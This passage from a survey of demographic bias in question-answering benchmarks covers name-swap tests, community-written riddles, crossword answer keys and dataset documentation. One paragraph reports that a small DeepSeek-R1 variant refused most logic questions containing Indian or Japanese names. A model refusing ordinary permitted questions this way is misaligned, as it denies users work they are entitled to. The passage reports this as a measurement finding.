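| TriviaQA | 934 | 5 points |

The lack of a significant gender gap is therefore fairly good evidence against a large overall gap in TriviaQA, but weak evidence against one in SQuAD. These figures are also optimistic, because several questions may be about the same person.

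Skewed data can hide a problem from developers as well as statisticians. Women appear in about 0.5% of the questions in SQuAD's development set. If a model's accuracy on those questions fell by 20 points, its overall score would fall by only 0.1 points, and a developer would probably not notice.

The benchmark paper *ListQA* (2026) reports that models did worst on lists about Africa and Asia. North America made up 78% of the dataset, so the overall score mostly reflected results for that continent.

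A benchmark's choice of people can also hide a gap in accuracy. If the women in it are more famous than the men, as some research on Wikipedia suggests, a model could score equally well on both even if it answers less accurately about women than about equally famous men.

Gor and colleagues recognized most of these limits. They saw reason for optimism about gender and nationality, but said that finding no evidence of bias did not show there was none.

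### DeepMind's partial repetition

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind repeated part of the analysis on Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. They used Natural Questions, quiz bowl and TriviaQA, but not SQuAD, and counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

As in 2021, accuracy was significantly linked to demographic group in some cases but not others. It was linked to occupation on TriviaQA and to country on Natural Questions, where Gor and colleagues had found no link. Letting Sparrow use search results improved its accuracy for every group on TriviaQA, but across the three datasets it created some significant differences between groups and removed others. The datasets were the same as in 2021, so they had the same shortage of questions about women scientists,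 which a better model could not fix.

### Changing the name and keeping the question

Gor and colleagues suggested replacing the people in questions with people from other groups. This works best when the model also gets a passage that contains the answer, because researchers can then change a name throughout the passage and the question without making the question harder for a careful reader.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, did this with BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, another relative of BERT. BERT's results on TriviaQA questions whose answer was a person show why such a test needs a control:

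| Names in the passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% |
| New names from the United States | 54.6% |
| New names from China | 44.8% |

Replacing the original names with Chinese ones lowered BERT's accuracy by 28.8 points, but American replacements also lowered it by 19, apparently because BERT had relied on what it knew about the original people. Only the remaining 9.8 points can be due to the names being Chinese. This gap was much smaller for the better models, at 3.1 points for RoBERTa and 3.9 for SpanBERT. Accuracy with French names was about the same as with American ones, and accuracy with Indian and Arabic names was usually between the American and Chinese results.

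Yan and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and how strongly a first name was associated with one gender. Their measure treated a very masculine name and a very feminine one the same, so this result doesn't show that accuracy was equal for men's and women's names.

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organizations in SQuAD 2.0 with African ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points for the large versions of three models. This is weak evidence of a problem with African names in particular, because they did not test new names from elsewhere for comparison. When Yan and colleagues tested BERT on SQuAD with new names that were not chosen to be African, also for people, places and organizations, its score fell by 2.4 points. Some of Siro and Ajayi's replacements also damaged the text. In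 one example, a sentence about the Normans giving their name to Normandy, a region in France, became one about the Aremu giving their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria.

### Name swaps with newer models

Changing names can still lower newer models' scores. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models recognize insincere politeness, renamed the characters in 508 questions without changing the dialogue or plot. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points. The new names did not represent any particular group, so a demographic test has to subtract roughly this kind of loss.

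In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) took 1,198 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K and replaced the names, foods, places and other cultural details with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. In one problem, Lisa and Peter selling chocolate bars became Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah selling sai bhaji, while the numbers stayed the same. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved it three times in a row.

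The drops across 14 models ranged from 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose changes were mostly not significant, to 5.9% for the small Llama 3.1-8B. Some of the errors came from unfamiliar content, such as the Haitian currency or the Pakistani family term "jija", so the test doesn't only measure how models react to names.

Memorization is another likely cause. Karim and colleagues say that models have probably seen GSM8K in training, which would help them more with the original problems than with any rewritten version. Testing a version with different American names and foods would have shown how much memorization contributed. One of their results does suggest that culture matters. Mistral Saba, a model trained on Middle Eastern and South Asian data, did better than some larger models on the Pakistani problems.

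*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested models on the same logic questions with names from seven nationality groups and with the letters X and Y. For 23 of 29 models, accuracy with each nationality's names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with letters. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 did 13 to 34 points worse with names, mainly because it refused to answer. It refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy was between 51% and 57% for every nationality. A single accuracy score would have made the refusals look like weaker reasoning.

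Models may make more errors when questions label people explicitly than when they use names. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities in a bias test with names typical of them, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Most models scored close to 95% when the context made the answer clear. When it did not, Claude Haiku was right only 38% of the time with nationalities and 41% with names.

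These tests suggest that unfamiliar names are a fairly small problem for strong models that are given the information they need.

### Changing the country and asking from memory

A model that answers from memory may instead fail because it never learned the fact. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and checking the answers against official figures.

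In English, eight models averaged 49% to 50% on the British and American questions but 20% on the Nigerian ones. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each got 28% of the Nigerian questions right and Grok 4.6 got 29%, while all three scored 66% to 79% on the British and American ones.

Language explained much less of the gap. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered average accuracy by 9 points, and letting the models reply in English hardly helped. The country where a model's developer was based did not seem to matter. The three American models had no consistent advantage on American questions over British ones.

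The 30-point gap is large, but it is based on a narrow set of facts. The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions came from one report on a 2024 survey. The report came out in 2025, so some models may have had little chance to learn from it. Afolabi and colleagues argue that timing is not the cause, because models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but only three questions used that census.

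They also tested Claude Opus 5 on 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of the questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn little from tables in PDF reports. A benchmark that covered only leaders and landmarks would not have revealed this weakness. This may help explain why Gor and colleagues found no effect of nationality, since their questions were mostly about people well known enough to have a Wikidata record.

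Other recent tests found smaller or less consistent gaps. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark of geographical reasoning, eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income regions than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 points. When the models could look facts up in a database, four were more accurate on high-income regions and five on low-income regions. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B got 66% of the questions about Africa right, compared with 59% for Europe and 62% for North America. The questions differed between continents, which could explain those results.

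*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models on 600 statements, divided equally among six regions. The models checked statements from the Global South less accurately than those from the Global North. But they were more than 98% accurate when given the correct document, which leaves little room for a regional gap.

The systems Gor and colleagues tested in 2021 always had text to work from, but people now often ask chatbots questions that the chatbots answer from memory. This is probably the most important change since then. Access to good sources seems to reduce the disadvantage for under-represented people, but only if someone has published those sources and the model finds them.

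### What models know about women scientists

Researchers have done much less to follow up the warning about women scientists. In the closest recent test, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, giving each person's name, role and field. A model counted as recognizing someone if it stated at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the prompt. Another model judged the answers. Recognition rates for made-up people were close to zero, so lucky guesses had little effect.

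Li and Shi inferred gender from first names and left out ambiguous ones. The gap is the average share of models that recognized the men minus the average share that recognized the women.

| Group | Men | Women | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science faculty | 252 | 77 | 8.5 points | 0.004 |
| Lesser-known researchers, first sample | 330 | 63 | 2.5 points | 0.48 |
| Lesser-known researchers, second sample | 60 | 22 | 5.5 points | 0.33 |
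| Writers | 62 | 80 | 1.5 points | 0.38 |
| Comedians | 20 | 16 | 1.4 points | 0.86 |

On average, about three more of the 36 models recognized a male computer scientist than a female one. The nonsignificant results for lesser-known researchers do not contradict this. Judging by its p-value, the first of those samples is compatible with any gap from 4 points in women's favor to 9 points in men's.

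Men also led by 21 points among actors and 27 among athletes, but Li and Shi attribute this to the men in those samples being more famous. The faculty result could have the same problem, because the comparison did not match men and women by seniority or citations. Citations would be an imperfect control anyway, since they explain only about a fifth of the differences in recognition.

The result also measures whether models have any information about a person, not how accurately they answer benchmark questions. But it shows that a gap can exist among scientists even when there is little sign of one among writers. Gor and colleagues feared that overall averages would hide this kind of difference.

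None of these newer studies repeats the 2021 comparison of men and women within each profession. The number of questions needed in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a gap d is roughly

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,300 questions on women scientists and as many on men. The two sets would also have to be equally difficult. One way to do this is to choose women and men with similar careers and ask where each person studied or what they discovered.

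## What changes when communities write their own questions

The accuracy tests so far mostly used questions that outsiders had chosen, sometimes with the names changed. Another approach is to ask members of a community to write new questions in their own language. For *CulturalRiddles*, 167 native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities in 45 countries.

### How volunteers wrote the riddles

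A community here means the speakers of one language in one country, such as Spanish speakers in Peru. The organizers recruited unpaid writers through social media and personal networks. Writers had to identify with the community, speak its language well and know basic English, so they were probably more educated and more often online than many others in their community.

The target was 100 riddles per community. Eight shared topics, such as politics, sports and everyday life, had ten riddles each. Writers chose two more topics themselves, most often related to food. The Japanese set includes riddles about public bath etiquette.

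Each riddle gives an indirect clue to a short answer. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so "9/11" means November 9, the date of several events in German history. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Some models answered with the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A second native speaker checked that each riddle was clear and solvable and that its answer was correct. A checker from the community is more likely to recognize a local slur than an editor who has never heard it, as was the case with BEANER. The organizers removed only eight riddles in their content review and kept others about painful history, such as slavery and dictatorship, because they are part of how the communities remember events.

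### Scores by community

*CulturalRiddles* tested 28 model configurations, each of which answered 6,090 riddles once. Native speakers graded 59% of the 170,520 responses. Fixed rules and a pair of language models graded nearly all the rest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 79.4% correctly, followed by GPT-5.5 with 76.3%. But no model scored above 22% on riddles in Lumasaba, a Ugandan language, or Mongondow, an Indonesian one. The median model scored 73% on riddles from the United States and between 0% and 9% on those from each of the eight hardest communities, six of them African and two Indonesian.

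With about 100 riddles per community, a score of 22% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a gap this large can't be due to chance. But it can easily be missed in an overall score, because Lumasaba and Mongondow are only two of the 57 communities in the main results. Leaving them out would raise Gemini's overall score by two or three points.

Accuracy was lower for languages with fewer pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

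| Pages in the language | Accuracy across all models |
|---|---|
| At least 10 million | 37.0% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 30.8% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 18.0% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 12.7% |

The pattern has exceptions. Swahili has over 100,000 pages but was still among the hardest languages. Sudanese Arabic was also among the hardest, though the team had only a page count for Arabic as a whole, which is a poor measure of how much people have written in or about Sudan.

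To estimate how much of the difficulty came from language, the team gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities. It left out 41 translations that contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models scored about 69% in communities whose languages have the most web pages, so translation closed about a fifth of the gap:

(32.4 − 22.1) / (69 − 22.1) ≈ 0.22

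This estimate is rough because a translation can lose a pun or make a clue more obvious, and no native speakers graded the English answers. In a separate check, the models used as graders accepted some wrong answers from the strongest models, but each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the key. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 11.8 points when it could search the web. A Kenyan riddle in Swahili asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", meaning the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. They had evidently connected the nickname with the railway but missed that the question was about its home. More web pages about a community might not prevent that kind of mistake.

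### What makes a riddle difficult

The team also used a form of logistic regression to compare sources of difficulty:

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + model + riddle + language + community + topic

Each named term raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer, and the method estimates how much each term varies. Differences between models accounted for 38% of the total variation. The variation that came from the benchmark itself divided as follows:

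| Source | Share of the benchmark's variation |
|---|---|
| Individual riddle | About 60% |
| Language | 24% |
| Community within a language | 13% |
| Topic | 2% |

Communities can still matter despite the large share of variation from individual riddles. In an average of 100 riddles, easy and hard ones mostly cancel out, which reduces the riddle component from 60 to 0.6. The language and community components don't shrink, because all 100 riddles share a language and a community. Together these two components total 37, or about 98% of the expected variation between community averages.

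Only seven of the 51 languages appear in more than one country, which makes it harder to separate language from community. The differences between countries that share a language can be large. Models averaged 28.5% on riddles in simplified Chinese from China and 46.3% on Chinese riddles from Singapore.

### One writer or a whole community

The regression has no term for the writer. Most communities had only one or two writers, so some of what looks like a community's difficulty may be a writer's style. If *n* writers contribute equally to each set, and their individual styles are unrelated, then

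apparent community variation = real community variation + writer variation / *n*

A community's average retains all of the variation between writers when it has one writer, but only a fifth when it has five. Four of the eight hardest sets (Lumasaba, Mongondow, Buginese and Luganda) each had one writer, while the American set had five and the Persian set ten. The Japanese set also had one writer but was among the easiest, so having a single writer doesn't in itself make a set hard.

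Some of the sets look like the work of one person. In the Luganda set, 98% of the riddles end with a first-person question such as "Who am I?", and 98% of the Japanese riddles end with a short question such as "What is it?" The paper presents these as forms that communities favor, but they could just as well be personal habits, like those that helped BERT recognize individual question writers.

The Lumasaba set has a more serious problem. It supplied 38 of the 41 translations that contained their own answer, which is more than a third of the set. One was "I am the art of making pottery. Who am I?" The writer seems to have often described the plain meaning of a local word. If so, the low score may reflect gaps in the models' Lumasaba vocabulary more than gaps in their knowledge of customs. But the five models got only 21% of the 41 right even in English, possibly because some of the expected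 answers were local terms with only a loose English translation.

Adding more writers would help only if researchers knew who wrote each riddle. The public dataset credits writers by community and doesn't attribute individual riddles, so other researchers can't measure how much the riddles vary by writer or create training and test sets with no writers in common.

Writers' use of AI may also have affected the scores. In a survey of 76 writers from 43 communities, 39.5% had used AI to brainstorm and 5.3% to paraphrase or co-write riddles. Brainstorming with AI could have raised scores by steering writers toward subjects on which models already do well. But 46.1% of the writers had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty, and any who kept the ones that the AI got wrong would have lowered scores. The paper reports only overall percentages, so we can't tell whether either practice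 was more common in the communities with the hardest riddles.

The paper also doesn't report how many other members of each community could solve the riddles. A third of the surveyed writers thought their riddles relied mostly on well-known facts, and 26% thought theirs were mostly regional or local. A score of 22% would be less damning if many Lumasaba speakers also got the riddles wrong.

### Valid answers that score nothing

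Because native speakers graded so many responses, *CulturalRiddles* provides a good test of exact match. The rule would have missed about 47% of the answers that the full grading process accepted. An exact-match score is really the product of two things:

exact-match score = share of answers that are valid × share of valid answers that match the key

The second factor, the share of valid answers that matched the key, varied a lot between models. Counting all valid answers raised accuracy by 64% to 166% for every model but the smallest, so the share ranged from about 38% (1 / 2.66) to 61% (1 / 1.64) among these models. Two models at these extremes that both answered half the riddles validly would score 19% and 30% under exact match. The choice of rule also changed the actual ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking moved from fifth place to third after review.

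Many of the missed answers probably differed only in spelling or wording. Graders marked about a sixth of the correct answers as a "different valid answer", though they often disagreed about labels like this.

The crosswords that Saxton-Knight and colleagues built from these riddles show that the answer key can reject valid answers. Giving models the answer lengths raised their scores by 22.8 points, but most of that gain disappeared when valid alternatives also counted as correct.

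For example, GPT-5.5 changed COCACOLA to COKE when it learned the answer's length. Both answers named the right drink, but only the second matched the key. GPT-5.5 began to match the key on 272 clues after seeing the lengths, and on 129 of those it had already given a listed alternative. The lengths ruled out 91.7% of the listed alternatives.

Some changes involved more than a name. For "Slavery in the South Under Another Name", GPT-5.5 first answered SHARECROPPING, which graders had accepted, and then switched to JIMCROWLAWS, the answer in the key. Whoever wrote the key had effectively chosen between two readings of history, one about a system of farming and the other about a system of laws, and a model that gave the other answer would get no credit.

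This lets a dataset's makers influence results even on questions that a model understands. A model trained on more text by people who share the vocabulary of the answer key's writer is more likely to give the expected word. Recruiting writers from the community makes the key more likely to use local words, but the key can still favor one speaker's words over another's. The gain that remained when alternative answers counted as correct doesn't exactly measure better understanding, because the list of alternatives was incomplete.

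### Current models on the crosswords

Saxton-Knight and colleagues tested newer models than the original riddle study did. These are the percentages of answers that matched the key for six of the 11 configurations:

| Model | Clues only | With lengths | With lengths and some letters | Crossword, answers listed | Crossword, grid filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.7 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
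| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.2 | 80.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.8 | 83.1 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.6 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.9 | 76.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9 | 66.5 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The scores in the first column are lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.4% on the riddles, partly because they count only answers that match the key. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.3% on the crossword clues when it wasn't given the answer lengths. The tests also differ in other ways; for example, the crossword test gives all of a puzzle's clues in one prompt. Some of the Claude scores include second attempts with clearer instructions.

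Gemini 3.7 Flash gave many correct answers in a list but could place hardly any in a grid. A crossword score can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to a community's culture.

Making the grids also removed some of the writers' work. Puzzles in scripts that attach vowels to consonants, as many Indian scripts do, kept an average of 82.7 riddles, compared with 98.5 for alphabets. The team left out the Chinese, Thai and Kannada sets because it couldn't build suitable grids for them. A puzzle's format can therefore determine whose questions are included, as can the need for short names in newspaper crosswords.

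### Translated questions

Translating an existing benchmark is a cheaper way to test models in many languages, but it keeps the original makers' choice of questions. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, came from English-language sources. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) released it in 42 languages as *Global MMLU* and had 200 annotators look for questions that depend on a particular culture, region or dialect.

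The annotators reviewed 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and marked 28% as culturally sensitive. Among the sensitive questions, 84.9% of those with a single region tag were about North America or Europe, and 86.5% of those with a single culture tag were about Western culture. Of the Western questions that named one country, 73.9% were about the United States. A Yoruba translation of the test can therefore still include questions about American law.

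Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the sensitive and the neutral questions. Compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, an average of 5.7 models changed places on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. Culture may explain some of this difference, but neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the overall one. The sensitive group is also smaller, which makes its ranking noisier, and 56% of it comes from the humanities, compared with 10% of the neutral group.

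Marking the questions is still useful because it lets developers report results for the two groups separately, but it can't add the questions a Nigerian exam writer would have asked.

### Local exams

For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that local people had already written. They collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school exams, professional tests and driving tests in 52 countries. About 40% of the questions came from earlier benchmarks. The dataset covers 1,926 exams, an average of about 44 per language, so one person's habits should affect it less than they would a set of 100 riddles. However, a national history exam may still reflect the government's view of what citizens should know.

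GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored about 77% on a sample of the collection. It did worse on some local material, such as Persian professional certification exams, where it got 43.2% of questions right, compared with more than 66% in Persian geography and sociology. Romanou and colleagues warn that such comparisons mix the effects of regional knowledge and subject difficulty.

History allowed a fairer comparison, because some countries test both their own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. Both exams are in the same language, so weak language skills alone can't explain the pattern. But the exams may differ in difficulty, and far more people have written about world history than about, say, Armenian history.

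### Writers, language and web coverage

Community-written questions have exposed weaknesses that a translated benchmark could miss. But as with *USA Today*'s change of editor, several things changed at once, including the writers, language, subjects and style of question, so we can't tell whether the writers' identity caused the low scores.

A cleaner test would combine two sources of questions with two languages, keeping the format the same:

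| Who wrote the questions | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | A | B |
| Community members | C | D |

If the letters stand for accuracy, C − D measures the effect of language on the community's questions, and A − C measures the effect of changing the writers when everyone uses English. The translated riddles provide C and D, which differ by about 10 points, but there is no matching A or B. MMLU can't supply them because its multiple-choice questions are too different from riddles.

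Even the full test would not show how much web coverage matters. Community members may write harder questions because they choose subjects with few web pages, or because they write less familiar clues about equally well-covered subjects. Giving both groups the same list of answers would isolate the effect of the clues, but it would also prevent writers from choosing their own subjects, which is one of the main reasons to recruit community members.

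## Datasheets and other records of who made a dataset

Several earlier comparisons were impossible because nobody had published who wrote each question. Since 2018, researchers have proposed standard forms for recording how a dataset was made. Most of these forms describe the dataset as a whole, and people tend to use them to name whoever collected the material rather than whoever wrote it.

### What the forms cover

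Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement describing the people behind it. Their term "speakers" covers everyone who produced the language, including in writing, while annotators labeled or transcribed it and curators chose what to include. They asked for the statement to include the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of speakers and annotators. Curators have no heading of their own, and their demographics appear only as an example of what could go under "Other".

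In these terms, a crossword constructor is a speaker. An editor is a curator when choosing puzzles and a speaker when rewriting clues. A data statement that used only the main headings could therefore describe the constructors well but include little about the people who decided which puzzles to print.

Bender and Friedman tried the format on about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. They could describe the 16 expert annotators in detail: 13 women and three men, aged 20 to 40, most of them white Europeans. They knew only the country of residence of the 1,065 crowdworkers. To describe the people who wrote the tweets, from more than 1,500 accounts, they relied mostly on impressions and general facts about Twitter users.

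The current version of the data statement format is stricter about evidence. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, tell dataset makers to describe each role separately, distinguish self-reported information from estimates, and state plainly what is unknown. The header also names the curators and gives their affiliations and roles.

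The better-known form is the datasheet, a structured document that records why, how and by whom a dataset was made. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover who created the dataset, who collected the data and what they were paid, whether any of the data might offend, and how users will be told about corrections. No question is specifically about the backgrounds of the people who wrote the text. Gebru and colleagues expected each field to add its own questions, and gave the example of asking about the native language of people who label language data.

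A datasheet can leave out the people who wrote the data. George Ho, who built a collection of cryptic crossword clues as a hobby, answered most of these questions conscientiously in its datasheet. Ho named himself as the dataset's sole creator and the only person involved in collecting it. Both answers are correct, but neither covers the people who wrote the clues. Each row of the dataset has the puzzle's date and name and a link to the blog post it came from, but doesn't name the constructor.

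The card for the Berkeley crossword data on Hugging Face is less informative. Its tag for language creators is "found", meaning the researchers gathered existing text. The license is listed as "unknown", and the field for the paper contains only a note that more information is needed.

Other formats mostly cover people whom researchers recruited, so they suit crowdsourced questions better than clues from a newspaper. Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format, has an extension with a field for annotators' demographics. The Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist for authors includes annotators' basic demographics and location, while the checklist for the NeurIPS conference covers crowdworkers' instructions and pay.

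In the European Commission's 2025 template for summarizing the training data of general-purpose AI models, developers list large public datasets and the websites they scraped most, but they don't have to describe who wrote or edited the material. They could list a newspaper's website without mentioning its crossword constructors or editors.

### How completely people fill them in

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. They recorded which items on a list based largely on the datasheet questions were covered on each dataset's download page.

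| Information | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Earlier uses and their results | 95% |
| Who created the dataset | 86% |
| Who cleaned or labeled the data, and their pay | 11% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Possible offensive content or bias | 3% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Corrections | 0% |

The study first appeared in 2023, so some of these pages may have improved since then. It also did not count information that appeared only in a paper. This fairly tests what a person sees when downloading the data, but it understates what the creators disclosed elsewhere.

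On Hugging Face, 44% of the datasets had some information about the people who cleaned or labeled the data, while none of the 75 datasets in the other repositories did. Rondina and colleagues credit the tags in Hugging Face's dataset cards for the difference. But a tag can be as vague as "found", so a count of completed fields can overstate how informative the records are.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026) scores data cards for completeness and compares the scores with the datasets' tags. Cards for datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to be less complete (rank correlation −0.384, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The paper suggests this is because large groups are hard to coordinate, though the correlation can't confirm it. Datasets with many makers seem to have some of the weakest records. Popular datasets had more complete cards, so Rondina and colleagues' figures, which cover only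 popular datasets, may be better than average.

Model developers seem more willing than dataset makers to warn about misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope, compared with 2% of the datasets in the earlier study. The two studies used different definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that dataset makers could do more.

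The layout of a form may also affect the answers. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread these questions through the form. They didn't measure the effect, but their experience suggests putting a question about the people who made the dataset next to the routine ones about publisher and date, rather than in a section on ethics.

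*AdaQE-CG* also proposes a way to write cards automatically. The method could copy details from a paper into an empty card, but it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because they wanted dataset creators to think about their choices while there was still time to change them.

### A draft for newspaper crosswords

The table gives draft entries about the makers of a dataset of clues from several American newspapers. The last two columns show what the Berkeley paper and card describe and what the *Down and Across* paper describes.

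| Entry | Draft answer | Berkeley | *Down and Across* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Newspaper, for each clue | Totals for 26 sources; no field in the sample record | *New York Times* throughout |
| Date | Day and clue number, for each clue | Totals by year | Range of dates |
| Constructor | All names in the byline, with suspected pseudonyms marked | "Thousands", without names | Nothing |
| Editor | Editor on that date; author of the final wording unknown | No names | Nothing, but the dates imply Will Shortz |
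| Gender and race | Voluntary survey, published as totals with the response rate | One figure for women at the *Times* | Nothing |
| Acceptance | Separate account for each newspaper, including who may submit and who rewrites clues | Experts write and check the clues | Nothing |
| Known offensive entries | *Times*, January 1, 2019, 2-Down: BEANER, also an ethnic slur; the editor apologized | One slur, not quoted | Nothing |
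| Groups that nobody can count | Rejected constructors, people who never submitted, and survey non-respondents | General warning about diversity | Nothing |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues were still settling release terms with the *Times* when *Down and Across* was published, so the files they eventually shared may have had more fields than the paper describes.

Some of the missing information would have been easy to keep. Wallace and colleagues published charts of their clue–answer pairs by publisher and by year, so they must have had both for most pairs. Storing the publisher, date, constructor and editor of all 6.4 million training pairs would take only about 100 megabytes, at four bytes per field.

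Constructors' names are harder to add after a crossword dataset has been built. XWord Info covers every *New York Times* crossword since 1942, so anyone with a puzzle's date can look up its byline. Without the date, a researcher has to search for the clue and answer, and a common pair may appear in several puzzles by different constructors.

Removing duplicates causes a similar problem. Kulshreshtha and colleagues kept only one copy of each clue-answer pair within each part of their data, so if three constructors had used the same clue for the same answer, one row would represent all three. A good record would therefore list every appearance of a pair, even if the pair occurs only once in the dataset.

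For most older clues, the accurate entry for the author of the final wording is "unknown", because archives lack the drafts. Newspapers could avoid this gap for future puzzles by saving each submitted clue with the printed version.

The entry for gender and race should include the number of people who didn't answer. Suppose 540 of 900 constructors respond to a survey, and 170 of them are women. Women make up 31% of those who answered, but their share of all 900 could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the 360 who didn't answer are women, to 59%, if all of them are.

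The list of offensive entries also needs a warning that it's incomplete. Ho thought that clues from widely syndicated newspapers were unlikely to offend, but the BEANER puzzle came from the most prestigious crossword in the United States. Ho did point out that offensive content is hard to spot in cryptic crosswords, because it can be in the wordplay even when the answer is harmless.

### What a record for each clue makes possible

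A collection of cryptic crossword clues on Hugging Face already has columns for publisher, date and author, with 144 different values for author. The author is blank in the sample rows from the London *Times*, but users can at least see which clues have no author listed.

With constructors' names, researchers could make the annotator-disjoint splits that neither crossword collection offers, keeping each constructor on one side. Collaborations complicate this. If a share x of constructors goes into the test set at random, the chance that a puzzle by two people has one on each side is

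2x(1 − x)

With x at 20%, researchers would have to discard 32% of two-person puzzles, or else keep regular partners together.

Pseudonyms can also put one person's puzzles on both sides of the split. According to XWord Info, the early *Times* constructor "Marie C. French" may have been Mabel C. Daggett, who made the previous puzzle and taught French. If so, guessing gender from the first name would give the right answer, but a program would treat her as two people.

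Splits by publisher would allow the test suggested earlier for the *Los Angeles Times*, in which a model trains without most of one newspaper's clues. Splits by editor need more care, because editors at the same newspaper worked in different periods. The Berkeley collection is especially weak for comparing Shortz, who took over at the *New York Times* in 1993, with the previous editor. It has few puzzles from 1993 to 1996, when that comparison would be most useful, because the newspaper's puzzles from those years were unavailable. Comparing two newspapers in the same year would avoid both problems.

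Dates and publishers also expose copying. Saul Pwanson's archive revealed the repeated puzzles in *USA Today* and Universal, a discovery he described in a talk called "How a File Format Led to a Crossword Scandal". If the archive had held only clue–answer pairs detached from their puzzles, it would have shown repeated clues but not the repeated puzzles.

A record for each clue would also make corrections easier. If a newspaper withdrew a puzzle, the dataset's maintainers could publish the puzzle's date, and everyone with a copy of the dataset could delete the same rows. The maintainers would also need to number the versions, since scores on a test set with and without those rows aren't strictly comparable. Ho corrects or deletes rows but doesn't keep older versions available, so researchers who want to repeat an earlier experiment need a saved copy of the version it used.

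The Berkeley ethics statement can't be used for any of this, because none of its information is attached to particular rows. Its figure for women constructors describes the *Times* as a whole and doesn't identify which clues are by women. A reader could follow the reference to *Slate*, learn that the slur was BEANER, and search the file for that answer, but this wouldn't help them find the rest of the puzzle or a disputed clue that the statement doesn't mention.

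### Consent, names and small groups

Crossword constructors who agreed to have their names printed above a puzzle did not necessarily agree to have their race or gender attached to thousands of rows of training data. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographics for the whole dataset rather than for individuals, and using ranges when a group is small. A crossword dataset could follow this advice by keeping the byline with each clue and publishing demographics only as totals.

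Replacing the constructors' names with code numbers would add little protection, because anyone with the date could look up the byline. Attaching a disputed clue to a constructor's name could also be unfair without explaining that an editor may have written it. The entry should also name the newspaper and the editor, and state that it isn't known who worded the clue.

Kraft and colleagues followed a similar approach with the people who helped them review benchmark papers. They collected demographics in a separate questionnaire with its own consent form, and reported only that the group, including the authors, ranged in age from 25 to 60, came from five countries and was about one third female. They found that the benchmark papers gave almost no such details.

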